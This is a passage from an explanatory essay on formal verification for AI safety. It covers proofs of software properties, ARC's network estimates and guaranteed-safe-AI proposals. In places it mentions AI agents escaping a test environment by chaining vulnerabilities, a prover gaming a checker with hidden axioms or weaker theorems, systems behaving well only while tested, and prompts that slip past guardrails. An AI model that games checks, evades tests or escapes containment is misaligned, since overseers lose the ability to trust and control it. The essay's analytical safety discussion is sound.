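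The next network that ARC studied closely has 432 parameters and handles lists of ten. ARC worked out roughly what five of its 16 neurons do but couldn't turn this into a good estimate of the network's accuracy, which is 95.3%. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to find an estimate that matched sampling on this network. Gross and colleagues' transformer has almost 20 times as many parameters, but its algorithm is much simpler to describe.

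Depth remains a problem even for networks with random weights. In 2026 ARC acknowledged that its methods break down as networks get deeper, and opened a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes to improve them. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the second phase used networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons and closed on 17 October.

For trained networks, ARC plans to monitor training and record structure as it appears, because someone could scramble a finished network's weights so thoroughly that studying them would show nothing beyond the network's inputs and outputs. If finding the explanation took as much computation as training, the total computation would double. The estimator would also have to handle the inputs that real users send, which follow no known formula.

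In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher writes that the group does not yet fully understand even one nontrivial case of using a network's structure to improve an estimate. He thinks the next step is to find good toy examples, and says continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

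## Open-source software: proofs against years of random testing

Training does not arrange a network's weights in a way people can follow, which makes proofs about networks harder. Programmers write ordinary software one step at a time, usually with a reason to think each step is safe, and a proof can follow those reasons. In October 2026 Anthropic and the start-up Theorem tried proving properties of such software on a large scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. All of them were already in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously tests open-source software on random inputs, so we can compare proof and search on the same code.

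### How fuzzing works

Fuzzing means running a program on masses of semi-random inputs to see whether it crashes. A programmer first writes a fuzz test, a short function that takes any string of bytes and passes it to the library. The fuzzer then does the following:

1. Start with a few sample inputs.
2. Pick one and change it at random, for example by flipping some bits or deleting a stretch.
3. Run the test and record which parts of the code ran.
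4. If the input reached new code, keep it as a starting point for further changes.
5. If the program crashed, save the input as a counterexample. Otherwise return to step 2.

The usual oracle is whether the program crashed. Testers strengthen this oracle by compiling in checks that stop the program as soon as it reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Without these checks, such an error might go unnoticed during the test but still give an attacker a way in.

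Random testing is much more efficient when the fuzzer records which code each input runs. Suppose a file must begin with a fixed four-byte code. Random bytes match it about once in 4.3 billion tries. But if the program compares the bytes one at a time, each correct byte leads to new code, and the fuzzer keeps that input and varies it further. It then needs about 256 tries per byte, or roughly a thousand in total.

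GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* shows what can happen without this feedback. A flaw in Evince, a document viewer, let an attacker take over an Ubuntu computer if the user opened one malicious file. OSS-Fuzz had missed the flaw because the viewer depends on outside libraries. Even Poppler, the PDF library Evince uses, relies on other libraries from which the fuzzer got no feedback, so the fuzzer never tested many of the paths through them.

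### Turning a fuzz test into a theorem

A fuzz test already defines most of a property in the sense used here. The input set is every string of bytes, and the requirement is that the program doesn't crash. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that for any input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all.

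A proof can cover every possible input because it reasons about the code instead of running it. Suppose a function reads a number n from the first byte of its input and copies the next n bytes into a buffer with 16 places, numbered 0 to 15. If n is 200, the function writes far past the end of the buffer. A fuzzer would find this mistake almost immediately, and the programmer would add a line that rejects any n above 16.

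To prove the repaired function safe, one needs an invariant, a statement that stays true however often the loop runs. If i is the number of bytes copied so far, the invariant is i ≤ n ≤ 16:

1. At the start i is 0, and the new line has made sure that n is at most 16, so the invariant holds.
2. The loop copies another byte only if i is less than n. Then i is at most 15, so the byte lands inside the buffer. Afterwards i goes up by one and is still at most n.
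3. Because i rises each time, the loop must end when i reaches n.

The same three steps would work for a loop that runs 60 million times. Branch and bound on a neural network has no such shortcut, since each undecided neuron can double the number of cases. In software, the difficulty is finding the right invariant for every loop, and the invariants in real programs are far more complicated than this one.

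Anthropic and Theorem applied the method to programs compiled into instructions for RISC-V, an open processor design. The proof therefore has to follow every value through the processor's registers and memory, which makes it much longer than a proof about the C code, but it also rules out crashes that the compiler introduced. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the main advantage of the approach is that nobody has to rewrite existing software in a language designed for verification.

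### Why a model can't bluff the proof checker

Claude wrote its proofs for Rocq, a program formerly called Coq. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), the computer scientist Georges Gonthier used it in 2005 for a 60,000-line proof of the four-colour theorem, the statement that four colours are enough to give neighbouring regions different colours on any map.

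The proof checker is Rocq's kernel, a small core program that applies a fixed set of logical rules. Suppose Claude's proof for the copying function claimed that i ≤ n and n ≤ 16 imply i ≤ 15. The claim is plausible but wrong, because i could be 16. No rule allows that step, so the kernel would reject the proof, however confidently Claude explained it.

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that this makes writing proofs one of the best uses for language models. A model that cites a nonexistent lemma or skips a case wastes some computing time and has to try again, but it can't get a false theorem past the proof checker. Proof-producing neural network verifiers also leave the checking to a separate program.

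Even when the kernel is correct, a dishonest or careless prover can get around it by adding an axiom, which the kernel accepts without proof, or by proving an easier theorem than the one intended. People can guard against both by fixing the theorem in advance and listing every axiom the finished proof uses. The cryptography company Succinct looked for such shortcuts when it had Claude verify the mathematics behind its system VEIL. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that Succinct never caught the model secretly adding axioms.

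### 180 million lines of proof

Claude proved the no-crash property for 239 fuzz-test entry points in the 123 libraries, and EconoTimes reports that the work took a few weeks. According to OpenNET, the proofs come to about 180 million lines, or some 600,000 lines for a program with 18,000 instructions. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the total at a billion lines. The two totals may count different things, such as the finished proofs and everything Claude wrote while producing them.

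The standard comparison is seL4, a small operating system kernel whose developers proved that its C code does what its specification describes. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. At that pace, 180 million lines of proof would take 18,000 person-years.

That calculation makes Claude look better than it should. The seL4 developers proved a much stronger property, since a kernel can be free of crashes and still do the wrong thing. They also wrote their proof by hand and had good reason to keep it short.

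The most extreme ratio of proof to code comes from cJSON, a small library for reading and writing JSON data. A press summary of the project gives 391 lines of C and about 630,000 lines of proof.

| Code | Property | Size of the code | Lines of proof | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Behaves as specified | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 | 23 per line of C |
| cJSON | Doesn't crash | 391 lines of C | 630,000 | 1,600 per line of C |
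| Typical program in the project | Doesn't crash | 18,000 instructions | 600,000 | 33 per instruction |

The last row largely explains the second. The cJSON proof is of ordinary length for the project, so its compiled program probably has around 18,000 instructions too. That would be 46 instructions for each line of C, more than a compiler normally produces. Most of them presumably come from code outside the 391 lines, mainly the standard C library's routines for reserving memory and handling text. The compiled program includes that code, so the proof has to cover it.

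Nobody has to read these proofs, so longer ones only take more computing time and storage. Length used to be decisive when people had to write the proofs themselves. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), the proofs for CompCert, a C compiler verified in Rocq, are eight times as long as the compiler, and the effort this takes limits how much software anyone verifies.

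### What the random tests had missed

OpenNET reports that while building the proofs, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had not caught. One of them, in the XML library libexpat, made the program write past the end of a buffer on certain inputs. A proof attempt exposes such a bug because some step can't be completed. For instance, without the line that rejects large values of n, nothing in the copying function implies that i stays below 16, and looking for the reason the step fails leads to the missing check.

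The press summary also mentions a fault in a decompressor that appears only with an input of about 20 MB. Fuzzers rarely try inputs that large because they can run many more short ones per second. Yet such a fault can have a simple cause, such as a 24-bit counter that overflows after 16.8 million steps. Someone looking for an invariant has to ask how large the counter can get.

In a separate trial, according to the same summary, researchers planted seven bugs. Random tests missed five, while the proof missed none. If fuzzing finds two in seven such bugs, someone who thought a library had a 50% chance of containing one should still put the chance at 42% after fuzzing found nothing. But seven is a small sample, and whoever plants the bugs decides how hard they are to find.

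The proof caught every planted bug, as any sound method would have, because a bug that can crash the program on some input under 64 MB makes the theorem false. The trial is useful mainly as a check on the set-up, since a badly written theorem might have left out the kind of crash that the bugs cause.

It is also unclear how many of the bugs Claude would have found without writing proofs. Anthropic says AI can now find software bugs easily, and a model that reads code closely may notice a missing check without proving anything. A fairer test would have one copy of Claude try to prove the code safe and another search for bugs with the same computing budget. Even if both found the same bugs, only the copy writing proofs could show that no others of that kind remained.

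One advantage of fuzzing is that a crash shows the code is faulty, whereas a failed proof attempt may mean that the code is faulty or only that the prover wasn't good enough. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic is publishing specifications for targets that Claude could not prove, and it is still unknown whether the code for those targets is correct. The figure of 239 is therefore a count of successes, not a success rate.

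### What the theorem leaves out

The proofs describe each program as it would run alone, as a single thread, on a model of a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified version of Linux. OpenNET lists the risks this leaves out: several threads interfering with each other, libraries loaded while the program runs, and hardware that malfunctions.

The theorem covers only code that the fuzz test can reach. If a library has 50 functions and its test calls three, the theorem does not apply to the rest, or to those three when another program calls them in a different order. Anthropic inherited this gap by reusing OSS-Fuzz's tests, which spared it from writing thousands of specifications. The tests' writers had chosen them as good places to look for crashes, not to cover everything a library does.

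Where Claude had to fix a bug first, the theorem holds for the repaired version. Anyone still running the old one has no guarantee.

A program can also satisfy the no-crash theorem and be useless, like a decompressor that returns an empty file for every input. A more realistic fault is letting a user log in with an expired password. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such faults logic bugs, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the unwritten rules for how the software should work. They rarely cause a failure that automated tools can detect, so fuzzers miss them, and the theorem doesn't rule them out.

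In one case, Claude went further and proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression library, follows the published standard for its data format. This was possible because a standard existed, which is not true for most libraries.

### Closer to the programs people run

Few people use the exact programs that Claude verified. The proofs apply only to the RISC-V versions, and the project used the C library musl. Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with glibc, which is more complicated than musl. The repairs still benefit everyone, because a bug in the C code is usually a bug on every processor.

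A week after Anthropic's announcement, the security company Zellic published a proof for an x86 program that includes glibc. Leip (2026) believes it is the first published proof to cover such a program from launch to exit (*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). Zellic and its partner V12 began the work in mid-September, combining AI models with human experts. They used Lean, a proof assistant similar to Rocq.

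Leip illustrates the extra difficulty with strcmp, which compares two pieces of text. In musl on RISC-V, it takes 14 instructions with four branches. The version that glibc chose on Zellic's machine has 316 instructions with 45 jumps, because its programmers optimised it for speed on recent processors. glibc also calls strcmp before the program proper starts. During start-up, a simple C program on x86 executes about ten times as many different instructions as its counterpart with musl on RISC-V.

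The theorem assumes that the processor is the same model as the one on which Zellic developed the proof, that the operating system never refuses a request for memory, and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. The processor model matters because glibc picks its routines to suit the processor, so on another model the program might run code that nobody has verified.

The theorem guarantees that every run that reaches the program's main function ends in a specified way, but it allows the program to crash during start-up. Even a program that always crashed during start-up would satisfy it. One ordinary test run is enough to show that this program doesn't always crash there, a possibility the proof doesn't rule out.

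Google DeepMind covered much more code in November. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that proved security properties of the compiled code behind the messaging app Signal, on the ARM design found in most phones. One property is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals the current keys can't read earlier messages. A fuzzer can't look for violations of forward secrecy, because no single run of the program would crash or look wrong.

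According to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*, the agents found no new flaws in the parts they covered. They did not cover group chats, the phone apps, key generation, or attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing.

### Writing down the right requirement

The Signal proofs run to about 6.5 million lines. They depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and description of how an ARM processor behaves, which no checker can confirm are right. Agents wrote the proofs on their own, but people guided the writing of the specifications. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer could read the 26,000 lines in about 130 hours. Reviewing the proofs at that rate would take 16 years of full-time work, but this is unnecessary because the kernel checks them.

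So a person has to read far less than the whole proof, but has to read that smaller amount very carefully. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. They discuss a post by Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, who had a model formalise one of the company's software packages and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real. But the model had written both the formal description of the code and the requirements, so a successful proof would have shown only that the code was consistent with the model's interpretation of it, not that it was correct.

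Mistakes in the statement to be proved are common even in mathematics, where claims are much shorter than software specifications. OpenAI published hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, some with machine-checked files. In about 38 of 290 of those files, or 13%, the theorem was not the one claimed in the paper, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026). A proof checker can't catch this, since each file may contain a valid proof of a different theorem.

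At Succinct, too, a mistake in the part that people had to trust made one theorem weaker than the paper's claim. Claude proved the stronger version, although the weaker one would have been easier. The company found most of its issues only after building a tool to audit the work, and it advises others to build one early. The project took one to two times as long as writing the paper and uncovered a real bug.

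For much software, nobody knows exactly what the specification should be. Most people, for example, treat CPython, the standard program for running Python, as the definition of the language, oddities included. As part of the October project, Claude wrote a new interpreter for a subset of Python and proved that it follows a formal description of CPython's behaviour. No proof could show that this description matched the real CPython, so the researchers ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both interpreters. The results were the same in 99.95% of cases. OpenNET reports that the other 850 or so were known edge cases.

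Keles is very optimistic about formal verification, but he says the phrase "formally verified" doesn't give him much confidence in a system, because people use it for many different things. A buyer would learn more from the theorem, the list of assumptions, and how both were tested against the real system.

### The software around a model

These methods could make AI systems safer by securing the ordinary programs around them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped their test environment by chaining unknown vulnerabilities. A proof that no input can make the confining software write outside its own memory rules out one common kind of vulnerability, however capable the agent is. The agent can still escape if an administrator gives it a password it shouldn't have.

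The program that runs a language model mostly multiplies matrices, and engineers could in principle prove that it never crashes and always computes exactly what the weights prescribe. The model could still explain how to make a poison, because that answer would follow from the weights, not from a faulty line of code or a missing check that a prover could find.

Proving a theorem about the model's behaviour would require a formal definition of a harmful answer, to replace "the program crashes". The closest substitutes so far are oracles such as keyword lists and small classifiers, which make the errors described earlier. The proof would also require invariants for billions of weights that no programmer wrote, and Claude's success with C libraries is not evidence that such invariants exist. Proposals to prove advanced AI systems safe have to solve both problems.

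## The proposal to require proofs for advanced AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to give quantitative guarantees that an AI system is safe. Its 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Clark Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex. They note that aircraft and nuclear power plants already have to meet very strict safety standards. They think testing alone can't provide quantitative guarantees, because test results carry over to real use only if the inputs are similar, and an advanced system might recognise a test and behave well until it is over.

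### World model, specification and verifier

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" defines a guaranteed safe system as one that comes with three things. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world model is right, a verifier proves either that the system meets the specification or that the probability of it failing to do so is below some limit.

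Most of the properties in earlier sections concerned only a network's inputs and outputs, so they needed no world model. The exception was Bak and Tran's work on aircraft collisions, where the simplified equations of flight served as a world model.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. For world models, level 0 is no model at all, level 1 is a black-box simulator learned from data, level 3 is a model that experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model with a proven connection to the laws of physics. Level 5 also has no world model, because the property holds in every possible world.

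For specifications, level 1 is the intuition of human judges, and level 2 is a rule in plain language that another AI interprets. Level 3 is a set of hand-written formal rules for limited properties. Level 7, the highest, would describe everything people might want in every situation.

The table shows the levels for verifiers, with the nearest example from earlier sections.

| Level | What the verifier does | Nearest example |
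|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | No tests, or improvised ones | |
| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests | A fixed list of prompt injections |
| 3 | Generates random tests from a template | Simulated aircraft encounters |
| 4 | Adapts its tests to the system's answers | Automated search for prompt injections |
| 5 | Also uses the system's internal state | Fuzzing with feedback on which code ran |
| 6 | Would cover every input if it ran for ever | Unlimited random sampling |
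| 7 | Combines levels 5 and 6 | Gradient attacks with random restarts |
| 8 | Also knows how much it has left unchecked | BEAVER |
| 9 | Proves a limit on the probability of failure, possibly zero | The no-crash proofs for C libraries |
| 10 | Gives a proof short enough for people to check | The proof for the network with two ReLUs |

Only levels 8 to 10 count as strong guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, because people can read the proof checker instead of the proof, and the checker may be only a few hundred lines long.

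### Keeping a power grid in balance

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on such guarantees, and its *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2* names energy grid balancing as a possible use. To see how the components fit together, suppose an AI controller on a much simplified grid adjusts a set of batteries once a second to keep the grid's frequency near 50 hertz.

1. The world model assumes that changes in supply and demand move the frequency by at most 0.05 hertz per second in either direction, and that the batteries can move it by up to 0.1 hertz.
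2. The specification requires the frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz.
3. The verifier checks each adjustment before it takes effect. It accepts the adjustment only if the batteries alone would bring the frequency to between 49.55 and 50.45 hertz. Otherwise, a simple backup controller pushes the frequency towards 50.

The proof uses an invariant, like the one for the copying loop in the previous section. If the frequency is within the limits now, an accepted adjustment keeps it there for the next second, whatever happens to supply and demand. The backup can always find an acceptable adjustment, since even at 49.5 hertz it can raise the frequency to 49.6. The frequency therefore never leaves the permitted range, even if the AI controller is a neural network with billions of parameters that nobody understands. The proof needs no invariants for the network's weights because the verifier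 checks each output.

If a large power station fails and the frequency drops by 0.7 hertz in one second, the guarantee is worthless because the world model was wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including this possibility in the guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, the system meets the specification with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

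With an ε of one in a million and one step per second, the guarantee is 99.6% for an hour and 92% for a day, but practically zero for a year. A 99% guarantee for a year would need an ε of about one in three billion, which records can't easily support. If engineers checked ten years of data and never saw the model fail, the binomial formula would only put ε below about one in 100 million with 95% confidence, and only if the errors were independent. The real risk could be much lower, since the calculation treats every error in the model as a disaster.

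### Answering biology questions

A chatbot that answers biology questions is much harder to model. Suppose the specification is that no answer may substantially help someone cause an epidemic. The same explanation of how a virus spreads could help a nurse or a terrorist. The world model would have to predict who is asking, what they already know and what they will do with the answer.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. They write that a robust definition of harmful advice would need a very detailed world model. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to find out what the chatbot believes.

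In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that most of the AI threats people worry about are like the chatbot in this respect, because they involve people and other complex parts of the world. He doesn't expect strong guarantees against any of them in the near term.

### Can anyone define harm?

Dickson's example is misinformation. An authentic photograph can mislead people if someone shows it out of context, so a specification can't simply require every statement and image to be genuine.

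Developers could use a proxy that is easier to measure, such as a list of forbidden topics. But Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy may match our judgements in ordinary cases and stop matching them once a system optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. A chatbot that has to avoid certain words could learn to give the same dangerous advice in different words.

One reply is to specify the whole system instead of its parts. Nobody can formally define what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly in every possible image, but "the car doesn't hit anyone" is easier to define. The paper also lists narrower properties, such as that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials, or that AI hardware works only in a certain place or for a limited time. These safeguards are useful, but none of them defines what counts as harmful advice.

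Another reply is to let a trained classifier recognise harm and prove a limit on how often it would flag an answer. A June 2026 keynote, PLDI's *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), presented methods that certify "catastrophic conversational risks" and give stronger guarantees than benchmarks or red-teaming. The classifier's own errors still limit what such a certificate can prove:

$$\Pr(\text{harmful}) \le \Pr(\text{flagged}) + \Pr(\text{harmful but not flagged})$$

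Suppose a verifier proves that the classifier flags at most one answer in a million, while one answer in 10,000 is harmful but missed by the classifier. The limit on harmful answers is then about one in 10,000, and proving that the classifier never flags anything would lower it by only 1%. People estimate the much larger number, the rate of missed harmful answers, by labelling a sample of answers, which has all the weaknesses of ordinary testing.

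### World models that leave things out

Even with a good definition of harm, a proof applies to a mathematical model and not directly to the world. Dickson illustrates this with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal verification tool to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail, but they did not prove that it would land safely. By the figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore lower the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

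Biology is harder to model than a landing. Dalrymple and colleagues propose an AI system that verifies, for any given DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit. Dickson replies that predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes. A body has about 36 trillion cells, so if one were simulated for a year, the total time simulated, added up across cells, would be about 10¹⁸ times as long. Human cells are also larger and affect each other, which this figure leaves out. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects that such proposals require "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

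A commenter on Dickson's essay calls this a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues also propose DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, which is a much easier goal. A machine could compare each order with a list of known genomes, and engineers could prove that it never makes anything on the list. That proof wouldn't require simulating a body, but it also wouldn't cover dangerous sequences that nobody had listed. Dickson's objection is strong against the claim about any given sequence, but it has little force against this narrower one.

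Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI can seriously threaten humanity only if it can make complicated plans that reliably work, and that if such planning is possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. But a planner needs much less from its model than a verifier does, because an AI trying to escape needs to find only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to rule out every plan that might. A model might be good enough for finding a way out of a building and still be far too crude to prove that there isn't one. This is the difference between a Σ₁ and a Π₁ statement from the opening section.

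A world model can include a set of ways people might act, rather than an exact prediction of their behaviour, and the verifier can require the specification to hold for each of them. Like a relaxation, this is valid but can be very pessimistic. This works well for the grid, because a limit on total demand covers whatever people do in their homes. For the chatbot, the set would have to include a reader who wants to start an epidemic. The verifier would then have to reject any answer that could help such a reader, including much of what is in an ordinary biology textbook.

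Finally, proponents reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good argument for writing world models, but it doesn't show that the result should be called a guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that better theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Dickson says that the models structural engineers use give estimates, not proofs. If so, the history of bridges supports careful modelling more than formal proof.

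### Is this the machine in the proof?

Even an accurate model needs accurate data about the present state of the world. Dickson notes that Google scientists produced 1.4 petabytes of data by mapping about a millionth of a human brain. At that level of detail, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that physics alone isn't enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on the state of human cells. They suggest inferring that state from observations, with a cautious allowance for uncertainty.

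Buyers would face a related problem. Suppose a DNA synthesiser comes with a proof that it can't make smallpox. Dickson asks how the buyer can know that their machine matches the one in the proof, down to its chips and wiring. Somebody who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine it runs on. Dickson concludes that such proofs would require continuous physical inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

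In response, the proponents would verify the hardware as well. They would start with simple components, such as sensors and processors that reveal tampering or erase their secret keys when opened, and build larger systems from them. They acknowledge that attackers have already broken formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties. Tamper-proof components would make Dickson's inspections easier, but someone would still have to check that the factory built them as specified.

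Steve Omohundro, one of the paper's core authors, replied more broadly in the discussion of Dickson's essay. He agreed with most of the specific points but argued that engineers can design new systems to be verifiable and don't have to verify the ones we have now. He focuses on protecting infrastructure from AI attacks, for instance by proving that a system can't leak its cryptographic keys. An untrusted AI could design the new systems, as long as it supplied proofs that a trusted program could check.

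Another participant accepted that engineers could prove a program secure against attack, but not that they could prove it harmless to everything else. A proof that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in some database server elsewhere on the internet would need an exact description of that server and every other system the program might reach. A third pointed out that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure in a hidden place. Omohundro called this problem "potentially huge". His long-term solution requires all AI systems to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he expects the period before that to be the most dangerous.

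### What Gödel's theorem rules out

In June 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, announced a proof by Apostol Vassilev, published in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026). According to the theorem, no finite list of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

NIST's account builds on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list, and that is strong enough for basic arithmetic, can neither prove nor disprove some statements. Adding axioms to settle those statements leaves others unsettled. NIST compares guardrails to these axioms and argues that an attacker who adapts to them can always find a gap, because human language offers limitless ways to disguise a harmful request.

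The theorem can't apply to every system. A chatbot with the single rule "refuse everything" is robust against all prompts, so the theorem must assume that the system stays useful. It must also assume something about the length of prompts or the ambiguity of harm. If a model accepts prompts of at most 100 tokens, there are finitely many possible prompts. With a precise definition of harm, a list of all the harmful ones would be a finite set of guardrails that blocks every attack. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, that list could have about 10⁵¹⁸ entries, which would make it impossible to write down because of its size, not because of Gödel's theorem.

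Gödel's theorem applies only to theories rich enough for arithmetic, so restricted properties can avoid it. For example, a short list of rules for ordering fractions by size is enough to prove or disprove every first-order statement about "less than". Even in richer theories, the theorem shows only that some statements have no proof, and the statements engineers care about may still be provable. It didn't prevent Claude from proving that programs from 123 software libraries don't crash, and it doesn't prevent the proof for the simplified grid.

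The theorem is a much better argument against promising that no prompt will ever make a general-purpose chatbot say anything harmful. Even there, it shows only that a successful prompt exists, not that anyone can find it. The signature backdoor from the red-teaming section also has inputs that trigger it, but no attacker could find one in feasible time without the secret key. Vassilev's practical advice relies on this difference between a prompt existing and someone being able to find it. He recommends constant red-teaming, regular guardrail updates and plans for quick recovery, to make new exploits require more resources than attackers have.

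Young also argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying correct behaviour has fundamental limits. He shows that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete. However, NP-completeness does not make every instance intractable. Verifying ReLU networks is also NP-complete, and the best tool in the 2026 competition solved over 3,000 instances.

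### The Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple put the proposal into practice by leading Safeguarded AI, a £59 million ARIA programme. One part of the programme develops languages and software for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs. Another part was going to pay a dedicated team to develop AI that could use these tools.

ARIA cancelled the selection of that team in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. It would probably have chosen nobody. According to ARIA (2025), the work had become less valuable because ordinary AI progress was likely to soon provide many of the necessary capabilities.

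Dickson had predicted that major help from AI would come only with superintelligence, if at all. He accepted that AI would get better at proving theorems, but saw little evidence that it would help with models and specifications. He now looks too cautious about the timing for software, where Claude produced millions of lines of proof and some of the specifications in weeks. His doubts still stand for physical and social systems, because the software projects did not require a model of a human body or of how people respond to a false rumour.

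The programme has since turned towards software and hardware. ARIA's *Funded projects* gives its aim as using "fleets of AI agents" to model and verify critical systems. Several of the early theory projects have closed. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* announces £22 million for eight new projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. Their targets range from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. ARIA still describes the benefits as what success "could bring".

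*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes one of the projects, Keystone, in which researchers at Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland want to build software with machine-checked guarantees for running language models for many customers at once. A fault in such software could leak one customer's data to another who shares the processor, or let an attacker shut the service down. The researchers need to prove that neither can happen, which doesn't require defining a harmful answer.

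RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes similar protections in a design for data centres that protect AI models from the most capable foreign governments. The design combines one-way data links with formally verified protocols for communication between separate parts of the system. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues more generally that proofs can't remove every risk, but that verifying the parts engineers can define formally leaves an AI agent far fewer weaknesses to exploit.

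### What developers rely on now

Developers of the most capable models still rely mainly on testing, safeguards and evidence about what their models can't do. When the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October 2026, it gave more credit to the models' limited capabilities than to the company's safeguards. An argument from limited capabilities can be sound for today's models, but it gets weaker as models improve, and the developer has to make it again for each new model.

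Dalrymple and colleagues expect proofs to take less work over time, because developers could reuse specifications and verification methods. That is plausible for the software around a model. A proof that a program can't write outside its own memory remains valid when the developer replaces the model running inside it. Proofs about a neural network's behaviour don't carry over, because retraining changes the weights and the verifier has to start again.

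A developer that waits for proofs may also lose customers to one that doesn't. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but he thinks developers that build only tools for this would be uncompetitive with those that build generally capable AI. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves recommend a portfolio that includes red-teaming and other tests that take few resources, since nobody knows whether the stronger guarantees will be ready before the systems that need them.
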